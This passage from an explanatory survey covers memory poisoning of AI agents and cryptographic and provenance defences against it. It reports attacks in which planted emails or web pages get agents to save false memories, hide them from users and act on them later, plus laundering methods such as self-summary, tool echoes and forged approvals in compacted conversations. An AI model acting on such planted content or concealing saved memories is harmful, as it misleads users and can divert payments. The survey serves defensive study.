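| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about how to carry out tasks, but it acted on 60% of those already in the store. Its low rate of saving them would therefore be little help against an intruder who edits the database. The way an assistant presents documents and memories to the model also affects how many false memories the model saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

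When a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, it returned the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Counting every stage, the attack succeeded on 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests for beliefs and preferences, and 3.0% to 66.0% for tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of the 25 got the false memory saved on each site. They chose attacks that had already worked, so this result shows that the problem exists in real products but is little evidence of how common it is.

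An instruction not to save memories from outside content helped some models once an automatic process refined its wording. For beliefs and preferences, it cut the save rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. After the attacker adapted to the instruction, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%.

An attentive user might still catch the attack if the agent mentions what it has saved. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't tell the user, and acts on the memory in a later session. The paper's attack, MemGhost, uses a language model trained to write the email that plants the false memory. During training, the attacker tests emails on a private copy of a typical agent, and a judge model scores what the agent saved and what it told the user. The attacker then sends the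 victim's agent one email and sees none of the agent's replies.

The tests used a real mail server and 56 cases held out from training. Depending on the run, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule or when the user asked.

| Model and setting | Saved | Hidden from user | Later harm | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scheduled | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, user asks | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
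| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scheduled | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user asks | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, user asks | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 did well only because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies, which revealed the attack. Simple handwritten emails that told the agent to save something without mentioning it never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a test with only crude attacks would have made both models look safe.

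The reported rates of later harm probably overstate how often false memories in general lead to harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which the false memory, once planted, changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. Counting the other 92 as failed attacks would lower the rate for GPT-5.4 from 87.5% to roughly 47%.

Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming emails, missed 92% of the attacks. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked better in some cases. GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, but the complete attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases, mostly because the agent's report exposed it. Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in 33.9% of cases and the complete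 attack succeeded in 23.2%, so about two thirds of the saved memories stayed hidden. Asking for a report also requires a user to be present, so it doesn't help when an agent checks the inbox overnight.

### Cases outside the laboratory

OWASP calls this category of risk "Memory & Context Poisoning". Most of the public cases are demonstrations by security researchers on real products. In September 2024 Johann Rehberger published SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A web page could get ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory, and in later conversations those instructions made the app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out of the app, but when Rehberger published the attack, a web page could still get ChatGPT to save a memory.

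In 2025, Rehberger then targeted the memory of Google's Gemini with a delayed attack hidden in a document. MPBench includes attacks of this kind. The same year, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a malicious web page to poison the memory of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams disclosed attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One attack involved poisoned memory. Another, disclosed by Manifold Security, required no memory; it let a browser extension fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. These attacks too were found by researchers rather than caught in progress.

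The best evidence that this happens outside research comes from companies promoting themselves. In *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit*, published in February 2026, Microsoft's security team described companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. Microsoft found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies. This count of attempts doesn't show how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many users bought something because of it.

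Much less is known about criminal use. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers were still warning of such attacks in November 2026, but cases are hard to count because the harm comes well after the attack. If the office discovers in April that it paid the wrong account, it will probably start by checking the invoice of 24 March, which is genuine, and may never look at an email from three weeks earlier.

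## Using signatures and hash chains to show that a record is unchanged

If the office goes back to the note of 3 March, it will want to know whether the agent wrote "9082" or someone changed the number later. Cryptography can reliably show which happened, but Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, found few reports of logs protected this way.

### What each device proves

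A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns text of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the text gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that a record is identical to the text hashed earlier. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who replaces both the record and the hash stored beside it leaves no sign of the change.

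A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key to the calculation. The usual kind, HMAC, is built on a hash function. A valid MAC proves that someone with the key produced it for exactly this text. Checking a MAC requires the same key as making one, so any program that can check records can also forge them.

A digital signature uses two keys. The holder of a private key signs the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make one. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes.

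MACs and signatures usually protect one record at a time. A hash chain protects a sequence of records by computing each hash from the current record and the previous hash: $h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$, where $r_i$ is the $i$-th record and $\|$ denotes concatenation. Anyone who knows the correct final hash can verify all the records and their order.

A Merkle tree makes it quicker to check a single record. The software hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Given the correct root, an auditor needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes to prove that a record belongs to a log of $n$ records, or about 20 for a million records. *MemMark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for agent memory, builds a tree of memory decisions for each session, signs the root and saves each record's proof. An auditor can then check a surviving record even if the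 rest of the log is gone.

### Editing one record in a chain of three

Suppose the agent's store holds three records, and the chain begins from a fixed value $h_0$.

| Record | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | Norwick Paper: bank account ends 4417 | $h_1 = H(r_1 \,\|\, h_0)$ |
| $r_2$ | Norwick's invoices arrive around the 24th | $h_2 = H(r_2 \,\|\, h_1)$ |
| $r_3$ | The user wants payments made on Fridays | $h_3 = H(r_3 \,\|\, h_2)$ |

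An intruder with the database password changes 4417 to 9082 in $r_1$. The check that fails depends on how many of the hashes the intruder also replaces.

| What the intruder rewrites | First check that fails |
|---|---|
| $r_1$ only | Record 1: its text no longer gives $h_1$ |
| $r_1$ and $h_1$ | Record 2: its text and the new $h_1$ do not give $h_2$ |
| $r_1$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Record 3: its text and the new $h_2$ do not give $h_3$ |
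| $r_1$ and all three hashes | None in the store, but the new $h_3$ differs from a copy kept elsewhere |

If the runtime uses an HMAC at each step instead of a plain hash, the intruder can't calculate even the first new value without the key, so the check fails at record 1. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes a log built this way, with software that stops relying on the log altogether if any link fails. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, altered 200 signed records in a Merkle log, and the software detected every change, as the mathematics predicts.

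### Added, missing and outdated records

Anyone who has the last hash of a plain hash chain can add a record to the end. Requiring a MAC prevents this. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the server attaches an HMAC covering each memory's content, session and time, and the search ignores memories without a valid one. Against an attacker who could insert entries directly into the database but didn't have the key, this cut the attack success rate from 93–100% to 0%. Sharma assumed that the attacker couldn't change or delete existing entries. Separate MACs wouldn't reveal a deletion anyway, because each remaining record would still be valid.

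A chain reveals a deletion from the middle, because the next hash depends on the missing record. But if the intruder removes the last record, $r_3$, and its hash, the first two records still form a valid chain. To detect this, the checker must know how many records there should be, or what the latest hash is, from a source outside the chain.

Replacing the whole store with an older copy is harder to detect. Suppose the office discovers the fraud in April and corrects the note, and an intruder then restores a backup from 10 March. The backup contains the note with the number 9082, and all its signatures and hashes are genuine, so every check within the store passes.

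The remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how cloud applications use one. At each write, the software hashes the whole state, joins the hash to the current value of a counter in the processor, and signs the result. At the next read, the counter value in the signed state must equal the one in the processor. A backup from March has a lower counter value, so it fails this check.

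The counter must be stored where the intruder can't change it, since a counter saved in the same database would return to its March value with everything else. In *Opal*, Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) store an assistant's memory encrypted on a disk that they assume an attacker controls. The user's device keeps only a secret key and the counter, and the system checks for rollbacks on every request. An office without such a system could send its latest hash to an outside service every hour, but an intruder could still undo, undetected, anything written since the last hash was sent.

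Legitimate restores can also be dangerous. In all 10 trials in *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored after a crash repeated an action they had already completed, while agents without checkpoints never did. A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. Norwick could then pay the same invoice twice. This problem has received little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

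### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is an open-source Python package that screens every read and write between an agent and its memory store. The developer lists fields that should never change, such as the user's ID, and the package keeps a SHA-256 hash of each one to detect changes made outside the normal route. Other detectors look for injected instructions, leaked passwords or personal data, writes to protected fields, unusually large entries and rapid changes. A policy file determines whether the package allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds. The package also takes snapshots so that an operator can return the store to an earlier state.

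The hash check would cover Norwick's account number only if the developer listed it as unchangeable, and the check would then raise an alert when Norwick really did change banks.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, published in June 2026, reports a test in which the package caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. Fifteen samples are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 18% of legitimate records would still pass all 15 about one time in 20. Two of the missed attacks contained access tokens slightly longer than the expected pattern, and the third was an entry just under the size limit. None of the detectors is designed to catch ordinary false statements, so an entry such as "Norwick Paper: bank account now ends 9082" would presumably pass. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the current detectors "a first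 layer".

### When the agent signs the false note

Even perfect protection against record tampering would not stop the Norwick fraud, because a valid signature proves only that the key holder signed the note. On 3 March the agent, or the runtime signing on its behalf, held the key and signed the false note, so the note passes every check.

Rahman and Kim's experiment shows the same thing. Their attacker controls a plugin that has permission to write to memory, and uses it to plant notes claiming that the agent has already run a safety check. Accepting only signed notes left the attack success rate at 99% to 100% on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no defence. The set-up guarantees this result, since the plugin's notes always carry valid signatures. But the set-up is realistic, because in most of the attacks on memory stores described earlier, the agent itself saved the false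 record through the permitted route.

Giving each source its own key would help. Maxwell's software has separate keys for five kinds of content, including statements by the user and verified tool results, but none for the model's own prose or for untrusted text from tools. The database accepts only signed writes. In a test, it accepted all 200 authorised writes and rejected 50 writes of model prose and 50 signed with forged keys. If the runtime had classed the fraudster's email as untrusted, the agent could not have saved the email's claim directly as a fact. The same rule would apply to a genuine email from Norwick, so the office would need the user's confirmation or other evidence before saving its claims as facts.

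The separation fails if the model can obtain the keys, for example by running a command that reads a key file. Maxwell therefore keeps the signing key in a separate process that relays every tool call, and removes it from the settings that the tools inherit. A program running under the same user account could still read a key file on disk, so Maxwell requires a separate account or container when local code is untrusted. Replacing a key in Sharma's system invalidates every older memory, whereas Maxwell's log can link back to an earlier log signed with the previous key.

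*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) also keeps the key away from the model. The runtime carries out each tool call and attaches an HMAC to its receipt, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But this protection is lost if the runtime will sign any note the model gives it.

Rahman and Kim avoid that by logging only safety steps that the runtime has carried out itself. If the agent reads a note that it has already phoned Norwick to confirm the new account, the runtime looks for that call in its log. If the call isn't there, the agent has to make it. They ran 300 trials with reworded false notes on each of three models, and no attack succeeded. The check never blocked an agent that had done the safety step. Searching a log of 1,000 events took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a model call. The method protects only decisions that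 a developer has connected to the log, and an old phone call still counts unless the developer sets an expiry date. It also can't verify the account number, because the log can confirm that the agent opened an email but not that the information in it was true.

Norwick's signature would be the useful one for verifying the number. If Norwick signed its notices and the office had obtained the company's public key safely, the fraudster could copy a notice's style but couldn't forge its signature. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lists signed tool responses as one way to authenticate a source. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt, so that the evidence doesn't come only from the agent's side.

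*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes signing every stored embedding together with the document's hash, the time and the author, to "eliminate" the poisoning of document collections. This overstates what signing can do, because the signature would show only that a central authority had accepted the document under some author's name. If the office's software routinely submitted saved web pages for signing, the fraudster's page would get a valid signature too.

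A valid signature shows who published a tool, but not whether the tool handles data safely. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a text-recognition tool was correctly signed by its publisher, but it kept material from earlier calls and sent it out with the next request. It did so in every trial, under all seven configurations of the defence tested.

### MemLineage: signing what a memory came from

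Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, assume that an agent will sign some false notes, so they also record what each note drew on. Every entry in their memory store contains:

- an identifier, the content, and the writer, which may be the user, an agent, a tool or an external source;
- a hash of the original source data and another of the model's prompt at the time of writing;
- a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external;
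- a list of parent entries, with a weight for each;
- the time, and a random number used only once;
- the writer's signature over all the other fields.

The signature covers the trust level and the parents, so an intruder without the key can't relabel an entry. The software also adds a hash of each entry to a Merkle log. Deleting an entry adds a marker called a tombstone, which records the reason, and leaves the original hash in place.

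An entry counts as a parent if it was in the model's prompt when the agent wrote the new one. The weight $w(p,c)$, between 0 and 1, estimates how much parent $p$ influenced new entry $c$. The new entry's trust level is

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_p \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The new entry thus takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough.

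Suppose the fraudster's email has trust level 3 and its weight in the note of 3 March is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.3. The note then also gets level 3. When the agent proposes a payment to 9082, the software finds the retrieved memory that mentions this number and refuses the payment because the memory's level is 2 or higher. The agent can still use the note to answer questions. A developer can instead have the software ask the user, or replace the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill.

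If no parent exceeds the threshold, the new entry gets level 0, so a lack of evidence makes it fully trusted. Raising the threshold therefore makes the system less strict.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the prompt a weight of 1. This catches every recorded influence but marks many harmless notes as untrusted. A second model can estimate the weights instead, but this requires an extra model call for each write. Ouyang and Hou also describe a method that reads the model's internal attention values, but they leave testing it to later work.

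Their main test used scripted attacks and a scripted agent.

| Defence | Record from an unregistered writer | False record signed by the agent | False content the agent has rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and Merkle log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Since every run gives the same result, the table confirms that the software follows its rules but doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. The tests with live models were small. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document into memory and read the summary in a later session. It carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

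Ouyang and Hou also tested six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in only one. When they set up the agent to treat tool output as trusted instructions, the attack succeeded in all six, with or without signatures, and in none with MemLineage. With the payments refused, the agent completed two of the six user tasks. Substituting values from a trusted bill raised this to four. The benchmark supplied those values, but a real office would have to get them from a source such as its accounting system.

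The cryptography adds little delay. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a typical model call. These timings don't include running a second model to estimate the weights. In four harmless scripted workflows, the software did not wrongly refuse anything.

The weights are the weakest part of the design. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, a false claim that the agent has summarised five times becomes trusted. An attacker who lowers the email's weight to 0.2 needs only one step, and a note saved without any recorded parent is trusted from the start. Stricter settings closed all three gaps in scripted tests, but one of those settings, refusing actions based on memories without parents,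 would also block a legitimate instruction saved by the user. Ouyang and Hou used preset weights in these tests, so they did not measure how accurately a real model would estimate the weights. Louck considers such links too easy to break by laundering (making untrusted content look trusted) and instead fixes what a memory may authorise based on its original source.

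## Tracking where a memory came from

The office's software can stop the payment of 24 March only if it has recorded that the number 9082 came from an unverified email. Provenance is a record of which source a memory came from and which earlier texts went into it. Taint is an "untrusted" mark that passes from a source to everything derived from it. Ordinary software has used both ideas for decades. They are harder to apply to agents because a language model rewrites the data at every step, and the new wording may not show where the content came from.

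The basic rule is that a derived memory, such as a summary, is only as trusted as its least trusted source, because it can repeat any claim or instruction from that source. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) trace the rule to a 1977 policy by Kenneth Biba, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. In *ClawMMU*, a design they have not yet built, they also treat the model as a source of the lowest trust, since injected text can steer what it writes. Nothing the model writes can justify an action until the owner approves it.

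How well the rule works depends on how much text it covers at once. On 3 March the agent read a morning's worth of email, and the user also mentioned wanting payments made on Fridays. If the whole session takes its worst label, the user's own preference becomes untrusted too. *AgentKernel* (2026) rejects this approach because it would make most memory unusable, and labels each memory separately. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, go further and label each claim. For a claim $q$ in a memory $m$, they require

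$$\text{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \text{supp}(q)\},$$

where $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. A note that combines the Friday preference with the account number can then keep the user's authority for the preference and only the email's authority for the number.

The software still has to work out which observation supports which claim. Xu and colleagues match identifiers such as account numbers and web addresses, and when a match is unclear they keep all the candidates and use the least trusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can disappear when models paraphrase and combine their inputs, but that distrusting everything derived from an untrusted source would block much useful work.

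### How the email loses its origin

When the agent opens the fraudster's email, the runtime can still identify the source of the text because an email tool returned it. But the agent's note leaves out the sender. A week later, the memory system might merge this note with older ones and produce "The user pays Norwick Paper at the account ending 9082," which makes the fraudster's claim look like the user's established practice.

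Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by having six small open models summarise outside content into memory. The prompt asked for helpful notes but didn't mention sources. In cases based on the AgentDojo benchmark, 96% to 100% of the malicious notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something already confirmed. The attacks succeeded only 5% to 49% of the time, so a low attack success rate can hide that nearly every malicious note no longer shows where its content came from.

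Sometimes ordinary code loses track of where text came from before the model summarises it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested nine coding agents that summarise long conversations to free up space. Five first join the conversation into one string, with plain-text labels showing who said what, so text from a web page can imitate a label. In these five, a forged approval ended up in the summary as the user's own statement 87% to 100% of the time. The other four keep each speaker's role in a separate field, and the same attack never worked on them. In the vulnerable agents, a check that compared the summary with the user's real messages caught 77% of the forgeries and downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

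Keeping the roles separate during summarising doesn't help if the runtime then presents the summary as a message from the user. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and this happened in all of them. Codex was also one of the four agents that resisted the forged approval, but the results are compatible because Dabirsiaghi checked whom the summary named as the source of the attacker's words, while Fei and colleagues checked which role the runtime gave the summary.

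The placement matters when other software reads the latest user message to decide what the agent may do. In a banking test by Fei and colleagues, the user had named a payee, an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data, and the user then asked to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one method of writing the permissions and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

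A better summariser would not solve the problem, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Suppose a system sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it permits an action based on a record from a legitimate source, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote the record. Then

$$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A),$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the fraudster's email matches a genuine notice in format and in the kind of numbers it contains, the distance is 0, and the system will accept the false account exactly as often as a true one. Hidden commands are easier to catch because genuine notices rarely give orders to a model.

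The runtime has to record where text came from before the model rewrites it, and store that record outside the text. Fei and colleagues attach a message authentication code to everything the user says and keep the exact words each time the agent's history is compacted into a summary. The software that grants permissions reads only those words, while the agent still reads the summary. No attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked test runs. But this protects only details the user has given. If the user says "pay Norwick's invoice", the account number has to come from a document, and the software can't reject forged documents more often than genuine ones unless it verifies their source.

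### Three ways to launder a source

Louck describes three ways for an attacker to launder untrusted content.

- **Self-summary.** The agent rewrites the email as its own note, as it did on 3 March. The new text looks harmless, and a system that tracks derivation may lose the link to the email.
- **A trusted tool repeating untrusted text.** The agent passes the email to the company's document converter, which returns a tidy supplier record containing 9082. The converter works correctly, and a system that trusts its output now trusts the fraudster's number.
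- **Fake agreement.** The fraudster sends the email, publishes a web page and uploads a PDF, all giving 9082. Three records now support the false account and perhaps one supports 4417. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) warns that paraphrased copies on several pages can make a false claim the majority view.

None of these requires access to the database, and they defeat different defences. Checking the wording of each record misses all three. A reliable link from each record to its sender would expose the fake agreement, because its three records came from the same sender.

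### TMA-NM

Louck addresses this with a system called TMA-NM, short for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". Here, a defence is malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority by rewording, echoing or duplicating it.

A monitor in the runtime labels everything that enters memory according to the channel it arrived through. Statements from the user and from trusted tools can authorise an action, but outside content and the agent's own notes can't, though the notes can inform an answer. The text itself doesn't affect the label, so a fraudster can't make an email more trusted by adding "[Bank-confirmed]" to it.

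The label then spreads to whatever the agent derives from the content. A note based on the fraudster's email is as untrusted as the email. The monitor can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so it labels the tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted. TMA-NM handles the document converter this way.

The agent must be able to act on some outside information, or the office could never pay a supplier that really had changed banks. TMA-NM allows this if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves the specific action. Independent sources must have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and share no upstream data. The company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. A user's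 approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so changing the account number afterwards cancels it.

When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor follows these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the account number.
2. Find any retrieved untrusted memories that point to that value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
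4. Look for an unused user approval for exactly this action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

On 24 March the account number ends in 9082, and the note pointing to it has inherited the email's untrusted label. The monitor blocks the payment because the supplier register still lists 4417 and nobody has approved it. In April, Norwick's genuine email about the account ending in 6205 is also labelled untrusted when it arrives. The office can pay once the register and the bank both confirm the new account, or once the user approves.

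### The three results and their scope

Louck ranks labels in the order untrusted $\sqsubset$ agent $\sqsubset$ trusted. A defence $D$ gives each memory $x$ a label $D(x)$. The defence is malleable if some sequence $\tau$ of the three laundering methods can raise the label of some memory, so that $D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$. Otherwise it is non-malleable, and $D(\tau(x)) \sqsubseteq D(x)$ for every memory and every such sequence.

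The security condition is that no memory of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action without confirmation from at least $k$ independent trusted sources or a fresh user approval for that action. Louck tested it with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The system has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and $k = 2$. Within this bounded model, the results are:

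- **Insufficiency.** Any gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation link that depends on the content, is malleable and can reach a state that violates the security condition. The checker's example is short: the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- **Necessity.** If the monitor doesn't fix the origin when the agent writes a memory, the system can reach a state that violates the condition.
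- **Sufficiency.** A gate that bases authority on origin, and raises it only through $k$ independent trusted sources or a fresh user approval, is non-malleable and satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

Louck then extends the sufficiency result towards systems of any size. In the small model, the checker confirmed that a stronger condition, which includes the security condition, still holds after any single step, even from states the system could never reach. The argument extending this to any number of memories and sessions is partly by hand, and a fully machine-checked proof remains future work.

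The sufficiency result follows largely from the definitions. In the model, paraphrasing changes only the text and the derivation links, both of which the gate ignores, and the rule for permitting an action is the security condition itself. The proof shows that the design is consistent, but it assumes that the labels are correct.

The insufficiency result is too broad if taken literally, because a gate that refuses everything is perfectly safe. Louck's experiment with a model that scored memories for malice supports a narrower claim, that a gate based on content can't be both safe and useful. The only threshold that stopped every laundering attack also stopped every legitimate action.

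### Results on eight models

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All are now well behind the newest models. The tasks included making payments and purchases, changing settings and sending data out. The last column covers legitimate actions based on outside information that no trusted source had confirmed.

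| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundering attack succeeds | Unconfirmed legitimate action runs without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation links | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Permissions within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five set-ups completed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, so TMA-NM's zero attack success rate did not come from refusing every action. It stopped all 192 attempts at each laundering method, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. It also stopped all 1,152 attempts using four published attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence. In a test with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in half the runs without TMA-NM and in none of the 96 runs with it. The monitor kept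 the labels separately, so Mem0's rewriting couldn't affect them.

The comparison with other defences is weaker evidence, because Louck built simplified versions of them. The version that tracks derivation links, modelled on Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage, trusts a memory whenever the link is unclear, and the attacks are designed to make it unclear. Without any defence, self-summary succeeded 74% of the time, tool echoes 68% and fake agreement 61%. Averaging the first two rates with zero gives 47%, so this version seems to have stopped all fake agreement attacks but had no effect on the other two methods. In a smaller test on three models, Louck changed this version to refuse unclear cases. Self-summary then fell from 78% to 0%, but tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter version also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

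The version that manages permissions within one session stands in for CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that track untrusted data while an agent carries out a task. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *PerMIT* that this version treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted. So its failure doesn't show that CaMeL or FIDES would fail in every set-up.

### Two stricter designs

Xu and colleagues call their system a "non-amplification firewall" because rewriting a memory must never increase its authority. Its six levels of trust, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external content, trusted tools, the user's history, explicit user confirmation and the system itself. The level an action needs depends on the harm it could do. External content is enough for a search, but opening a saved workflow needs the user's history. Payments, emails, deletions and password changes need a recorded confirmation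 from the user for the same target.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time without a defence. When labels were intact, the firewall stopped every attack, including all 1,824 in the largest set. It also allowed legitimate actions that the user had confirmed, if the search found the record of that confirmation. When the researchers added 20 distracting memories to each case and retrieved ten records, only 79% of legitimate actions went through. Retrieving 20 records raised this to 99%.

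PerMIT restricts what the model can read as well as what it can do. A separate reader model, which has no access to tools, searches the untrusted memories and returns an opaque handle, such as "item 3", instead of the text. The main agent can pass the handle to a tool without seeing the text. On 24 March it would propose a payment to "the account in item 3". The software would then display 9082, its source and the user's original request, and a person or a checking model would accept or reject the payment.

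Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The other property compares two runs with the same typed input, timing and random choices but different untrusted memories. If the approval screens and decisions are identical in both runs, the agent behaves identically too:

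$$\text{DT}(\rho_1) = \text{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \text{Beh}(\rho_1) = \text{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

Here DT is the complete record of what the software displayed and what the reviewer decided in a run $\rho$, and Beh is the agent's behaviour. So hidden text can influence the agent only through what appears on the screen. A computer has checked the proofs for the system's single-user core, for runs of any length, which goes further than Louck's bounded check. The proofs assume that the software follows the model, and the property about tools also assumes that every approval is sound.

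PerMIT's tests provide weaker evidence about the approval step. When a language model did the checking, no attack succeeded on any of the four main models. But when the software approved everything, attacks still never succeeded on two of the four, and succeeded only 10% of the time on the other two. The checking models wrongly rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests.

The three designs would handle the Norwick payment differently.

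| | TMA-NM | Firewall | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the untrusted note? | Yes | Yes | Only after approval |
| Can a trusted tool's output alone justify a payment? | Yes, if its inputs are trusted | No | No |
| What allows payment to an account given in an email? | Two independent trusted sources, or approval of this payment | The user's confirmation of this account | Approval of this number for the payment tool |
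| Does an approval cover later payments? | No | It can; limits are optional | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness in PerMIT. An approval covers a value and a tool, regardless of the amount, date or purpose. If an employee approves account 9082 for a €20 refund, the agent can later send €20,000 to the same account without asking again. TMA-NM would ask for approval of each payment, which is safer but interrupts people more often.

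Jiang and colleagues also let users share approved memories, which gives attackers another way to fake agreement. Each verified identity can endorse an entry only once, and disputed entries go to a panel of other users. If reviewers are as accurate as Jiang and colleagues assume, a poisoned entry has a less than 0.9% chance of gaining community approval per attempt. The risk is higher when reviewers make the same mistakes, so a panel of copies of one model would offer less protection than its size suggests.

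### When the label is wrong

All three designs need the runtime to know where content came from. Louck states this assumption explicitly, and Xu and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. Forging 10% of the user confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and wrongly marking 10% of risky actions as harmless let 11.2% through. With 20% of the source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but 19% of legitimate actions failed.

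A compromised tool is harder to deal with because its messages are properly authenticated. Louck tested this by letting an attacker control some of the trusted sources that confirm a value. Controlling one source was not enough. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, but requiring a third source to confirm the value reduced this to zero. When two sources shared upstream data, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the monitor counted the sources separately, but none did if it counted them as one.

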